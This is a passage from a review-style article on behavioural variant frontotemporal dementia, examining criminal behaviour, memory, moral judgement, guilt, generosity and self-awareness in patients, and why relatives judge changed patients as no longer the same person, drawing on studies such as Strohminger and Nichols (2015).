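| Traffic violations | 18.5% | 2.0% |
| Theft | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Sexual advances | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| Mismanaging money | 6.7% | 0% |
| Public urination or defecation | 0.8% | 0% |
| Other, such as threats, vandalism and stalking | 21.8% | 12.9% |

Some of these acts reveal more about a patient's values than others. A man who drives through a red light may have been careless or slow to react, whereas theft and sexual harassment usually require him to disregard someone else. Financial problems can have either kind of cause. Several patients with Alzheimer's disease forgot bills, but the records of those with frontotemporal dementia describe reckless spending, buying run-down property that was later sold at a heavy loss, and blackmailing younger relatives to cover debts.

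Of the 50 patients with frontotemporal dementia who offended, 41 did so more than once, compared with eight of the 15 with Alzheimer's disease. Forgetting the trouble an earlier offence caused was probably not the main reason for reoffending, since the patients with Alzheimer's disease should then have reoffended more often. Several patients with frontotemporal dementia could say, when asked, that their behaviour was inappropriate, yet they carried on and made excuses for it.

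The 42 per cent figure from Liljegren and colleagues includes every patient who broke the law, or who broke social convention badly enough to risk legal consequences, whether or not anyone reported it. Only 18 of the 119 patients had dealings with the police because of criminal behaviour. The researchers left out physical aggression, which they had covered in an earlier study, so the true share who did something illegal could be higher. The group included people with language and movement disorders as well as bvFTD, so the figure is not the rate for bvFTD alone.

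Case records have other weaknesses. The people reading the records knew each patient's diagnosis, which may have influenced what they counted. Doctors who suspected frontotemporal dementia may also have asked more questions about strange behaviour, although many reports came from nursing homes and from relatives who contacted the clinic themselves. Liljegren and colleagues could not question the patients, who had all died, and had no access to criminal records.

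Other studies give different rates but agree that the risk is greater in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease. Karcher and colleagues cite research by Janine Diehl-Schmid's group, who found criminal behaviour in 54 per cent of patients with frontotemporal degeneration and 12 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Veggi and Roveta report much lower figures from a study by Ginters and colleagues, which counted offences committed after diagnosis. In that study, 7.2 per cent of men and 2.0 per cent of women with frontotemporal dementia had offended, compared with 2.8 per cent of men and 0.4 per cent of women with Alzheimer's disease.

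The start date probably explains part of the gap. Many patients offend before anyone knows they are ill, and afterwards a family may take away the car keys and the bank card. The source of the data also matters. Haußmann, Krug and colleagues (2021), in *Delinquentes Verhalten im Rahmen frontotemporaler Demenzen und der Alzheimer-Erkrankung*, point out that official statistics include only offences the authorities learn of, and that people often don't report aggression by someone with dementia.

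The Swedish study also suggests that criminal behaviour depends more on where the brain is damaged than on having dementia. Among patients whose main abnormal brain protein was tau, 14 per cent showed criminal behaviour, compared with 59 per cent of the other patients. Many in the tau group had movement disorders that mostly damage the brainstem and other structures near the midline, while the other group more often had damage to the frontal and temporal cortex.

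### Ratings of personality

Most patients with bvFTD never have trouble with the police, and their relatives may notice only that they have become unreliable or cold. In *External validation of an integrative model of functional impairment*, Chatzidimitriou, Moraitou and colleagues (2026) studied 146 patients with mild bvFTD. People who knew the patients well rated their current personality on the Big Five Inventory. Less conscientious patients had more difficulty with everyday tasks such as paying bills and shopping. Apathetic patients had more difficulty too, partly because they were less conscientious.

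Conscientiousness includes responsibility and self-discipline, so it overlaps with moral character. But the same people rated both the patients' personality and their everyday abilities. Someone who sees unpaid bills piling up is likely to report both that the patient can't manage money and that he is disorganised. The ratings also cover only the period of illness, so they can't show how much anyone had changed.

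Neurologists had often heard from families that people with bvFTD had never been very sociable or considerate. In *The association between lifelong personality and clinical phenotype in the FTD-ALS spectrum*, Vinceti, Carbone and colleagues (2023) asked caregivers to describe 27 patients with bvFTD and 13 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a related disease that mainly affects movement, both as they were at the time and as they had been 20 years before their symptoms.

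The ratings supported only part of this impression. By their caregivers' account, the patients with bvFTD had been less extraverted and less open to new experiences than those with ALS. The researchers did not find a reliable difference in agreeableness, which is closer to kindness. Some of the coldness that relatives attribute to bvFTD may therefore predate the disease. But a wife who has spent five years with a rude and distant husband may remember him as colder before the illness than he was.

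Researchers could avoid relying on such memories by studying families with a genetic form of the disease. About a fifth of Piguet's patients carried a known mutation. If relatives rated carriers every year, starting while the carriers were still healthy, the ratings would show how the carriers' character changed as the disease began.

### How well patients remember

The contrast with amnesia depends on patients with bvFTD having good memories, and many do not. This was even harder to see under the 1998 criteria than under the current ones, because severe early amnesia ruled out the diagnosis. Rascovsky and colleagues found severe early amnesia in 15 of their 137 autopsy-confirmed cases. The specialists judged episodic memory relatively well preserved in 89 of the 120 patients with enough information. But they were comparing memory with the patients' own planning and other executive skills,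 so a patient with very poor planning could qualify with a mediocre memory.

In *How preserved is episodic memory in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia?* (2010), Michael Hornberger and colleagues challenged the idea that memory loss separates bvFTD from Alzheimer's disease. *Genuine Memory Deficits as Assessed by the Free and Cued Selective Reminding Test* (2023) cites their work among the evidence that people with early bvFTD can be as bad at recalling a list of words as people with Alzheimer's disease. When Hornberger and Olivier Piguet reviewed the research in *Episodic memory in frontotemporal dementia* (2012), there were still few systematic studies and their results conflicted, but many patients or their caregivers complained of memory problems.

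Poos, Jiskoot and colleagues' *Meta-analytic Review of Memory Impairment in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (2018) later combined the results of many studies and confirmed that memory is impaired in bvFTD. According to *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (2019), the review found that scores on tests of learning and recall overlapped by 37 to 62 per cent between bvFTD and Alzheimer's disease, so a doctor can't tell from a middling score which disease a patient has.

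Patients with bvFTD still tend to remember more than patients with Alzheimer's disease. *Can cognitive assessment really discriminate early stages of Alzheimer's and behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia* (Reul, Lohmann and colleagues, 2017) compared the two groups when they first came to the clinic. The patients with Alzheimer's disease were worse at both recalling and recognising words. But on most measures of memory, between a third and a half of the patients with bvFTD also had a deficit compared with healthy people of their age.

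Earlier studies of memory in bvFTD may have produced different results partly because they tested different patients. Wong, Flanagan and colleagues (2014), in *Contrasting Prefrontal Cortex Contributions to Episodic Memory Dysfunction*, mention differences in the stage of the disease, the type of memory test and the number of "phenocopy" patients, who have the symptoms of bvFTD but do not get steadily worse. Some of these patients may have a psychiatric illness instead. If they remember well, a study that includes many of them will underestimate how much bvFTD impairs memory.

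The type of test matters because a person who can't recall a word, such as "grapes", may never have stored it, or may have stored it and be unable to find it. Psychologists can check by giving him a cue, such as "a fruit". If the cue brings the word back, he has a problem with searching his memory, which people do partly with their frontal lobes. The 2019 review reports that cues restore normal recall in about half of patients with bvFTD, and that deficits in learning and storing information are about as common. In Reul's study, a third of the patients were impaired on every aspect of memory, including recognition, which is particularly sensitive to damage in the hippocampus.

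Piguet and colleagues found memory problems in an even larger share of their patients, 69 out of 110. Eleven of the 69 had no deficit in executive or spatial skills. Only 16 patients had the supposedly typical combination of poor executive skills with preserved memory and spatial skills. Piguet and colleagues propose removing preserved memory from the criteria.

Mild memory impairment is therefore common in bvFTD, while roughly one patient in ten has severe amnesia early on. *Looking beneath the surface* (2021) cites a study of autopsy-confirmed cases with the same figure. Patients with severe amnesia are of little use for a contrast with H.M. or K.C., because they have lost memory as well as changed in character. The contrast needs patients who still remember well, such as the 41 in Piguet's study with no memory problem.

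### Changed character and good memory in one patient

To show that character can change while memory stays intact, a researcher would need several kinds of evidence about the same person. The patient would have to do as well as healthy people his age on memory tests. These would have to cover recent events in his life, since values are unlikely to depend on the ability to remember lists of words. At about the same time, someone who knew him before the illness would have to describe specific changes in what he cares about. An autopsy, a genetic test or another biological test should also confirm the disease, because bvFTD is easy to confuse with other conditions.

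Fourteen of Piguet's patients showed no deficit in memory, executive skills or spatial skills. Because they did not meet the cognitive criterion, they must have had at least three of the five changes in behaviour to be diagnosed. All fourteen also had visible shrinkage in the frontal lobes. This is good evidence that conduct can change before memory measurably does.

This is weaker evidence about values. The patients' memory scores apparently came from a short screening test, which could miss a slight loss of everyday memory. The diagnosis was also uncertain, because eight of the 27 patients autopsied in the whole study had Alzheimer's disease. And a patient can meet the diagnostic criteria by becoming apathetic, bingeing on sweets and repeating phrases, without any clear change in what he thinks is right.

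Miller's seven patients had the clearest changes in values. He describes their memory as intact, though the American Academy of Neurology calls it only "relatively normal". Detailed accounts of changed values, normal memory for recent events and biological confirmation have each been reported in different patients, but no study seems to have combined all three in a single patient.

Memory loss is a poor explanation for the moral changes in bvFTD. If it were the cause, people with worse memories should behave worse. Patients with Alzheimer's disease generally have worse memories than patients with bvFTD, yet in Sweden they committed offences about a third as often. They may have had fewer opportunities, since confusion can keep someone at home, but that doesn't explain why K.C., who could recall no events, was polite and cooperative for decades.

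Memory loss might still make matters worse in patients who already care less about other people. A man who is indifferent to his wife's distress and also forgets it by the evening has even less reason to change his behaviour. Researchers could test this by comparing bvFTD patients who have poor memories with those who have good memories but similar damage to the frontal lobes. If the forgetful ones offended no more often than the others, memory loss would probably contribute little.

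## Which part of moral character frontotemporal dementia damages

A man with frontotemporal dementia who takes a watch from a shop without paying has not necessarily lost his values. He may no longer know that this is theft, or he may know but feel no guilt. He may no longer get any satisfaction from treating people fairly. Or he may want to leave the watch alone but be unable to.

A patient who steals may be able to state the rule against theft but not care about it, in which case he has kept the knowledge and lost the value, or he may hate what he is doing, in which case he still has the value but fails to act on it. Researchers have looked for damage to patients' knowledge, feelings, response to reward and self-control, and the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

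### Knowing what is wrong

Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005), in *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, gave an inventory of moral knowledge and two dilemmas to 26 patients with the frontal form of frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. The patients with frontotemporal dementia could still tell right from wrong on the inventory, which asks how right or wrong certain acts are, such as taking the last seat on a crowded bus. In *The Unique Predisposition to Criminal Violations in Frontotemporal Dementia*, Mendez (2010) describes four patients who broke the law although they understood what they were doing and still knew the moral rules.

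Such questions may be too easy, because people learn these rules as children and repeat them for decades. *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour* (Zahn, Green and colleagues, 2017) cites another study in which patients were more willing than healthy people to accept violations described with more context, such as running a red light at two in the morning. To judge that case, people have to think about what might happen, and a memorised rule helps less.

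Zahn and colleagues tested 19 healthy people and 19 patients, some with bvFTD, some with the semantic variant, and several with features of both. In the test of social concepts, participants saw a word such as "adventurous" and chose which of two other words, "courage" or "controlled", was more closely related to it. In the test of consequences, they read about an action and chose the likelier result. For example, someone who ignores an employer's requests is more likely to end up with a lower standard of living than to be violently attacked.

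| Test | Correct answers, patients | Correct answers, healthy people | Patients with impaired scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching abstract drawings | 92.8% | 90.6% | 1 of 19 |
| What animals do | 80.9% | 93.6% | 12 of 19 |
| Social concepts | 65.7% | 89.8% | 16 of 19 |
| Short-term consequences | 90.3% | 97.4% | 10 of 19 |
| Long-term consequences | 75.4% | 87.2% | 9 of 19 |

Guessing would get half the answers right, so the patients had lost much of their knowledge of social concepts. Six patients were reliably worse at social concepts than at long-term consequences, and one showed the reverse. Fifteen patients also had brain scans. Those who had lost relatively more tissue in the frontopolar cortex, the front tip of the frontal lobes, tended to do relatively worse on long-term consequences. Those who had lost relatively more in the right anterior temporal lobe tended to do relatively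 worse on social concepts.

Zahn and colleagues conclude that patients often behave badly because they no longer know what appropriate behaviour is, rather than because they can't suppress an urge. This is plausible for many people with the semantic variant. A man who no longer grasps what "humiliating" means may still care about a friend but fail to apply that concern properly, and so make a cruel joke about him.

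Lost knowledge is a less convincing explanation for bvFTD in general. Ten of the 19 patients had normal scores on long-term consequences. Nearly all had trouble naming ordinary pictures, so some of their errors with social words may come from a general difficulty with words. Knowing that a lazy employee may end up poorer is closer to prudence than to morality. The researchers compared the scores with brain volume, which does not show that the patients who knew least behaved worst.

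### Guilt, pity and embarrassment

A patient may still know the rules but have lost the feelings that motivate people to follow them. In *Impairment of prosocial sentiments is associated with frontopolar and septal damage*, Moll, Zahn and colleagues (2010) studied guilt, pity and embarrassment in people with frontotemporal dementia. They call these feelings prosocial sentiments because they lead people to care about others and worry about their own mistakes.

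Moll and colleagues also examined anger and disgust towards other people, to test whether patients lack prosocial sentiments simply because all their emotions have weakened. Loss of the prosocial sentiments was associated with poor function in the frontopolar cortex and the septal region, a small area deep in the front of the brain. Loss of anger and disgust was instead associated with poor function in the amygdala and the upper inner part of the frontal lobes.

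A patient could therefore be angry with someone who jumps the queue and feel no guilt about jumping it himself. General emotional blunting would not produce this double standard. Some unpleasant feelings even seem to strengthen in bvFTD. The review *Social Cognition Dysfunctions in Neurodegenerative Diseases* reports more envy than usual and more gloating over others' misfortunes.

Missing guilt is harder to separate from missing knowledge. To feel guilty about taking the watch, the man has to realise what the theft means for the shopkeeper. Zahn and colleagues think guilt depends on understanding the long-term consequences of one's behaviour, and they link both to the frontopolar cortex. A patient might then feel no guilt because he doesn't see that he has done any harm.

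But some patients can foresee the consequences of what they do. Zahn and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Mendez's group interviewed 16 patients about their own misconduct. All 16 could describe what might follow from it, but 12 were not "very concerned". Zahn and colleagues reply that clinical interviews may test only familiar rules and obvious consequences. That is a fair point about subtle cases, but if a patient knows that he could go to prison and isn't worried, more knowledge would probably not solve the problem.

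### Moral dilemmas and brain networks

Researchers have often tested moral feeling with dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In *Altered emotional morality in frontotemporal dementia* (2009), Mendez and Shapira compared "reasoned" dilemmas with "emotional" ones, in which the respondent would cause harm directly. Patients with bvFTD were more willing than healthy people to violate someone's rights for a better overall result, whereas patients with Alzheimer's disease answered fairly normally.

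The normal answers in Alzheimer's disease are puzzling because the disease damages the default mode network, a set of brain areas that healthy people use when they consider a personal dilemma. These areas are also active when people remember their past, imagine the future or think about other people's minds. bvFTD mainly damages the salience network instead, which includes the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex and is thought to help the brain respond to things that matter to the person.

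In *The salience network causally influences default mode network activity during moral reasoning*, Chiong, Wilson and colleagues (2013) proposed that the salience network normally engages the default mode network when a dilemma is personal. If so, damage to the salience network could disrupt moral judgement even while much of the default mode network still works.

Chiong and colleagues scanned the brains of ten patients with early bvFTD and 16 healthy people while they considered 21 dilemmas. In the personal dilemmas, the patients chose to violate someone's rights for the greater good 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the healthy people. The two groups did not differ reliably in the impersonal moral dilemmas (70 and 80 per cent). The patients also made fewer sensible choices in practical dilemmas with no moral content (83 and 100 per cent), so they were probably reasoning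 less well in general. The difference in the personal dilemmas remained when Chiong and colleagues took this into account, but the evidence for it was weaker.

Eight of the patients had usable scans. In the healthy people, activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a part of the default mode network towards the back of the brain, was higher during personal dilemmas than during practical ones. This increase was smaller in the patients, although the disease had not visibly shrunk that area.

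To find out whether a weaker signal from the salience network could be responsible, Chiong and colleagues used a method called Granger causality. They first predicted activity in the posterior cingulate from its own recent past, and then added the recent past of the insula. The strength of the influence is

F = ln(V₁ / V₂)

where V₁ is the variance of the errors in the first prediction and V₂ is the variance in the second. If the insula adds nothing useful, the two are equal and F is zero. The median was 0.045 in the healthy people and 0.016 in the patients. In other words, information from the insula reduced the error variance by about 4.4 per cent in healthy people and 1.6 per cent in patients.

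This difference appeared only when the researchers analysed the two areas alone. When they included six areas from three networks, they found no reliable difference between patients and healthy people. They suggest that the larger analysis may be less sensitive, which is possible, but the result still depends on one comparison with eight patients. Granger causality also measures prediction, and a third area could influence both the insula and the posterior cingulate.

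Direct damage to the vmPFC is a simpler explanation. This area is part of the default mode network, and it had shrunk in Chiong's patients. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients with less tissue in the vmPFC gave more utilitarian answers, even though most of the damage was in the anterior temporal lobes. Damage to the vmPFC and a weaker signal from the salience network could both contribute.

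If patients with bvFTD picture the victim less vividly and accept the killing more readily, they have probably also lost some of their aversion to harming people. Weaker imagination alone would not explain their answers, because people with hippocampal damage also have trouble picturing events, yet tend to refuse to kill in these dilemmas. A weaker aversion to harm would fit the loss of guilt and pity that Moll and colleagues reported.

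### Patients explain their choices

Few researchers had asked patients why they answered as they did. Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, interviewed seven patients and seven healthy older people about seven dilemmas. Only two involved harming someone for the greater good. In the others, participants had to say whether they would, for example, give money to a good cause or favour a relative over strangers.

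When describing how they felt about their decisions, the patients mentioned joy ten times and guilt once, while the healthy people mentioned joy twice and guilt five times. One patient, who was willing to give blood repeatedly to keep someone alive, found the decision easy and said it was "fantastic to save a life". When asked about their most important value, three patients and one healthy person talked about kindness.

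Antoniou and colleagues conclude that the patients' utilitarian choices came from positive feelings and a wish to help, rather than from coldness. But their patients were about as utilitarian as the healthy people. On a scale where lower scores mean more utilitarian answers, the patients averaged 15.1 out of 28 and the healthy people 15.7. The interviews therefore can't explain why patients in other studies were unusually willing to sacrifice someone.

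The interviews make it harder to describe everyone with bvFTD as selfish or emotionally empty, but they are also compatible with a loss of guilt. A patient could still enjoy helping while feeling much less discomfort about doing harm. One patient felt "empowered" to approve the removal of a man's kidney to help a family survive, while a healthy participant who considered sacrificing a nephew to save six strangers was horrified. Both may have wanted to save lives, but kindness also involves caring about the person harmed.

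Researchers should be careful about relying on what patients say they value. Five patients and one healthy person said they would not break a rule to achieve a goal, yet the patients were much more likely than the healthy participants to ignore the rules of the dilemmas. When the interviewer explained that a medicine would not work if two children shared it, one patient suggested splitting it. This was probably confusion or shallow thinking rather than dishonesty, but it suggests that saying "it's not good to break rules" requires little understanding or thought. Antoniou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe the patients' everyday behavior.

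### Giving when it costs nothing

Games with money measure people's choices rather than their opinions. In *Prosocial deficits in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia relate to reward network atrophy*, Sturm, Perry and colleagues (2017) devised a Giving Game for 20 patients with bvFTD, 15 with Alzheimer's disease and 39 healthy people. On each turn, the participant decided how much money to offer the experimenter. The researchers measured generosity by adding up what people gave when giving cost them nothing.

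The patients with bvFTD gave less than the healthy people, according to *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Emotional and Behavioral Disorders*. Greed does not easily explain this, because they gained nothing by giving less. Sturm and colleagues think that people normally share in the pleasure of someone else's gain and that bvFTD weakens this pleasure, which would leave patients with less reason to be kind.

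Apathy could have the same effect, since a patient who doesn't care about the game may choose a small number. The brain scans do not show which explanation is right. Patients who gave less tended to have lost tissue in the right pulvinar, part of the thalamus, while those who gave more tended to have lost it in the left ventral striatum, an area closely involved in reward. If generosity depended simply on a healthy reward system, damage to the striatum should have made people less generous.

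Reward also matters for social learning. People adjust their behaviour when a friend laughs at a joke or looks hurt by it. If a patient no longer enjoys the laughter or minds the hurt look, he has less to learn from, and his manners may gradually worsen. This might also help explain why most offenders with frontotemporal dementia in the Swedish records offended more than once.

A trust game can test this kind of learning, which the Giving Game can't. The player invests money over many rounds with partners who either repay him or cheat. A patient who keeps investing with a cheat may have failed to learn, forgotten who cheated him, or stopped caring about the money. Stephanie Wong and colleagues used such a game in *Should I Trust You?* (2017) and also tested people's memory of their partners, to avoid mistaking forgetfulness for trust.

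### How patients describe themselves

Patients with bvFTD often fail to notice how much their behaviour and personality have changed. *The Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-Monitoring Among Individuals With Neurodegenerative Dementias* describes this lack of awareness as early and severe, so researchers usually ask relatives instead. In *Double dissociation of social functioning in frontotemporal dementia* (Rankin, Kramer and colleagues, 2003), close relatives rated 16 patients with mainly frontal disease, 13 with mainly temporal disease and 16 with Alzheimer's disease, as they had been before the illness and as they were at the time of the study. The frontal and temporal groups had changed in different ways.

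Rankin's group then studied how the patients saw themselves in *Self Awareness and Personality Change in Dementia* (2005). Patients with frontotemporal dementia often described themselves as they had been before they fell ill. They may have been sincere, because a belief formed over decades when it was true can persist after the trait it describes is gone.

People with dense amnesia may also have an outdated self-image, because they forget the events that would correct it. Forgetting doesn't explain an outdated self-image in a patient with bvFTD who remembers last week. He may remember that his daughter cried at dinner but not see her tears as a sign that he has become unkind. He might also accept that one act was wrong without changing his opinion of himself.

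The blackmailer described by Karcher and colleagues seems to have done the latter. He acknowledged that one victim's complaint was justified, but he was almost completely unaware of his illness. He admitted he had changed in 2019, but only at work, where he had lost his motivation. By then he was also insulting his children and had broken a door at home.

Patients who named kindness as their most important value in the interviews by Antoniou and colleagues may therefore have been describing a value they used to have. If so, the interviews don't conflict with relatives' reports that patients have become cold. Researchers could check by asking patients what they value and then asking their relatives for recent examples of the patients acting on it. The relatives' answers would help show whether a patient still has the value or only the self-image.

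### Damage in childhood and in adulthood

Most people have had decades to learn right from wrong by the time bvFTD begins. The vmPFC might matter mainly for learning this, or mainly for using it afterwards. To distinguish these roles, researchers have compared people who suffered vmPFC damage as adults with people who suffered it as young children.

A patient known as EVR had a tumour removed from the lower part of his frontal lobes as an adult, and his social behaviour then deteriorated badly. But Zahn and colleagues note that he scored normally on a test of the consequences of different kinds of social behaviour. He had apparently kept his social knowledge but stopped using it well, though the test may have relied on familiar facts.

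In *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1999), Steven Anderson and colleagues described a different pattern in two patients whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. As young adults they had normal basic intelligence, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse, and punishment did not improve their behaviour. Unlike patients with adult damage, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems and treated them largely as a matter of avoiding punishment.

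In *Arrested Development* (2014), Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues gave simple moral scenarios to people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) had been damaged either early in life or in adulthood. Those with early damage were unusually likely to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. Those with adult damage rejected such selfish acts about as often as healthy people did, even though adults with this damage are often more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

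These results suggest that children need the vmPFC to learn to care about more than their own interests, and that adults who lose it can keep much of what they have learned. *Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia and Social and Criminal Transgressions*, a review, proposes that the disease damages an innate sense of morality. The contrast counts against reading this to mean that the vmPFC contains that sense, because losing the area in adulthood should then harm moral judgement about as much as losing it in infancy. Much of the relevant knowledge must be elsewhere in the brain by adulthood.

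Few patients have such early damage, and their injuries vary. Even in the same family, parents may also punish a difficult child more than an easy one and trust him less, and other children may avoid him. Some of his later selfishness could come from these experiences rather than directly from the injury.

Still, Anderson's patients could remember events but grew up to steal and lie, whereas H.C., whose hippocampi never developed normally, grew up friendly and even-tempered. This difference suggests that a child needs the vmPFC more than episodic memory to acquire a decent character, though nobody has given H.C. the same moral tests, and part of her hippocampus remains.

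Adults who develop bvFTD should therefore still know most moral rules at first, as Mendez and colleagues' patients did. They may lose more of this knowledge later, as the disease spreads through the temporal lobes. Researchers disagree about whether patients know what is right, perhaps because they tested people with damage in different places or at different stages of the disease.

### Caring less or failing to hold back

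A patient with bvFTD may make a rude remark because they fail to hold it back or because they are indifferent to the person who hears it. Doctors often describe such misconduct as disinhibition, as if every patient were struggling against an urge. Some probably are. Many people with bvFTD repeat actions they seem unable to stop, and patients with the semantic variant who steal because they feel compelled to take an object may still disapprove of theft.

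Karcher's case illustrates the confusion. Blackmailing someone by e-mail gives a person more time to reconsider than grabbing a watch does, and the experts thought the man had failed to restrain himself mainly because he was indifferent. People usually restrain themselves because they care about something else, such as the victim or their own future. A man who no longer cares about such things has no reason to hold back, even if he still could.

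Zahn and colleagues point out that a patient who doesn't realise where his behaviour will lead may look impulsive even if he has no trouble suppressing an urge. To show a true failure of control, researchers would need evidence that the patient understood the harm, cared about it at the time and acted anyway.

Remorse could provide some of this evidence. Someone who still holds a value should usually be upset when he violates it, and try to make up for it or avoid doing it again. A letter of apology, like the one Karcher's patient wrote, is weaker evidence, because he may have written it only because he knew he was expected to apologise. Nine of the 16 patients interviewed by Mendez's group played down the effects of what they had done. That looks more like indifference than remorse, though healthy people make excuses too, often because they feel guilty.

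A lack of remorse isn't conclusive either. An apathetic patient may feel regret but make no effort to express it, and a patient with severe memory problems may not remember what he did. The most informative patients are those who remember the act, know that it was wrong, understand the consequences and still don't mind. *Neurodegeneration Behind Bars* describes this combination in bvFTD as a separation between knowing that an act is wrong and being concerned to avoid it. A patient like this has lost a value, unless he never cared about such things in the first place.

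The 12 unconcerned patients interviewed by Mendez's group are therefore better evidence of changed values than any of the dilemma studies. The Giving Game results also suggest a loss of concern, unless apathy explains them. Patients who have lost social concepts may still care about people and hurt them by mistake. It is hard to say what has changed in patients who would sacrifice one person to save five, because someone who cares deeply about all six could make the same choice.

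Doctors could learn more by offering patients help with self-control. A man who keeps stealing but wishes he didn't should be glad if his wife offers to do the shopping or a shop assistant agrees to walk round with him, while a man who no longer minds stealing has no reason to accept, except to avoid being caught. Patients would need to understand the offer, and some might refuse because they don't think they are ill. But a patient who accepts when there is no risk of punishment probably still cares about not stealing and needs help acting on that value.

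## Whether a changed patient is still the same person

Relatives may pay more attention to a patient's character than to his memory when they decide whether he is still himself. A wife who does all the shopping so that her husband can't steal may say he is no longer the man she married, even if he remembers their wedding, which on Locke's view would make him the same person. Clive Wearing had forgotten nearly all of his life, but his wife still recognised his love for her.

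### What relatives said about three diseases

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, tested this idea with an online survey of 248 relatives and friends of patients, mostly spouses or partners. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had ALS, the related disease that mainly affects movement. The ALS patients served as a comparison group because they were severely ill but their minds had often changed little.

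The participants rated the severity of each patient's symptoms. They also rated how much the patient had changed on a list of traits since the disease began, from −2 (shows the trait much less) to 2 (shows it much more). In a separate survey, other people had rated how closely each trait relates to morality. Strohminger and Nichols used the 15 traits rated most closely related, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 rated least related, such as humour, creativity and energy.

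Four questions measured perceived identity, meaning how far the patient still seemed to be the same person.

| Question | Scale | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
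| How deep are the changes? | 0 (superficial) to 100 (deep) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? | 1 (not at all) to 4 (all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

Frontotemporal dementia changed perceived identity most and ALS changed it least, with a difference of about one and a half standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). Frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease differed by just under half a standard deviation. All three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree, so greater disability does not explain why patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed more changed. Even for frontotemporal dementia, relatives' average answer about the "same person underneath" was almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so the typical relative had not concluded that the old self was gone.

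Strohminger and Nichols then combined the three groups in one statistical model to estimate how strongly each kind of change predicted perceived identity change. Moral change had a coefficient (β) of 0.73. If two patients differ by one standard deviation in moral change and are alike on the other predictors, the model predicts a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Aphasia, the loss of language, had a much smaller β of 0.15. The coefficients for amnesia (−0.03), depression (0.03) and the non-moral traits (−0.005) were close to zero.

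### Problems with the ratings

The same person supplied every rating of a patient. A woman who feels she has lost her husband may rate his honesty lower, so the two ratings would be correlated even if his honesty had not changed. General bitterness does not fully explain the link, because it should also have lowered her ratings of his humour and intelligence, and ratings of non-moral traits did not predict ratings of identity. But the moral traits included loyalty, gratitude and compassion, the ones a hurt spouse is most likely to think the patient has lost. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking a brother or a nurse to rate the patient's traits and the wife to judge whether he is still the same person.

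Strohminger and Nichols considered whether a failing relationship makes a patient seem like a different person. They compared this model with one in which identity change damages the relationship, and the second had the larger coefficient (0.70, against 0.42). This is weak evidence about cause and effect because everyone answered only once. Following the same couples for several years would show which change came first.

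The participants came from online support groups, where people may be having an unusually hard time. Someone whose spouse has mild Alzheimer's disease and is as kind as ever has less reason to join. The participants also reported the patients' diagnoses themselves, and the study treated frontotemporal dementia as a single category, so that group may have included patients with variants other than the behavioural one.

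For the patients with frontotemporal dementia, Strohminger and Nichols ran a further model that measured moral change by four symptoms instead of traits: antisocial behaviour, reduced empathy, loss of inhibition and apathy. Moral change had a β of 0.80, and no other symptom had a reliable effect. Apathy is a doubtful measure of moral change, because a husband who sits in silence all day may seem like someone else without having become dishonest or cruel. The result was the same when the 15 moral traits replaced the symptoms, so apathy does not account for the whole effect. It may still have contributed, since a patient who no longer does anything for anyone will probably get low ratings for generosity and duty too.

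The evidence about memory is weaker than the evidence about morality. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* (2015), Strohminger said that memory loss itself doesn't make someone seem like a different person. But the combined model used one rating for amnesia and 15 for moral change. A single rating is less precise, which tends to shrink its coefficient.

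The model for Alzheimer's disease used a better measure of memory, based on five ratings. The coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, about half that for moral change (0.52), and was not statistically significant (p = .097). With only 114 patients, the real effect could be zero or about as large as that of moral change. Strohminger and Nichols also entered the memory ratings separately, and none had a reliable effect, but this test is not very informative because five overlapping ratings divide any shared effect between them. It is reasonable to conclude that moral change matters more to relatives than memory loss does, but not that memory loss has no effect.

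### What relatives mean by "not the same person"

Philosophers distinguish numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, from similarity. Two new cars of the same model are alike but are still two cars, and a repainted car is still the same car even though it looks different. *Nothing Personal* (2018), by the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, argues that many experiments on personal identity fail to make this distinction. On their account, a woman who says her husband is not the same person means that he is very unlike his former self, not that he has ceased to exist and someone else now has his body.

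In *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* (2018), De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues replied that similarity can't explain the pattern of people's answers. Suppose Bob is kind at 20 and later becomes a cruel man who kicks dogs, or starts out cruel and becomes kind. He changes by the same amount in both cases, but people are more likely to say he is still the same person if he improves. De Freitas and colleagues explain this by a common belief that everyone has a morally good "true self". People who believe this think Bob becomes his true self when he turns kind and loses it when he turns cruel.

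De Freitas and colleagues also think that relatives mean it literally when they say a patient is no longer the same person. People who knew Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through the front of his brain in 1848, said that he was "no longer Gage". The researchers think these people really felt that the man they knew had gone. Gage would still have had the same birthday and owed the same taxes, but the researchers think those facts concern only his legal identity.

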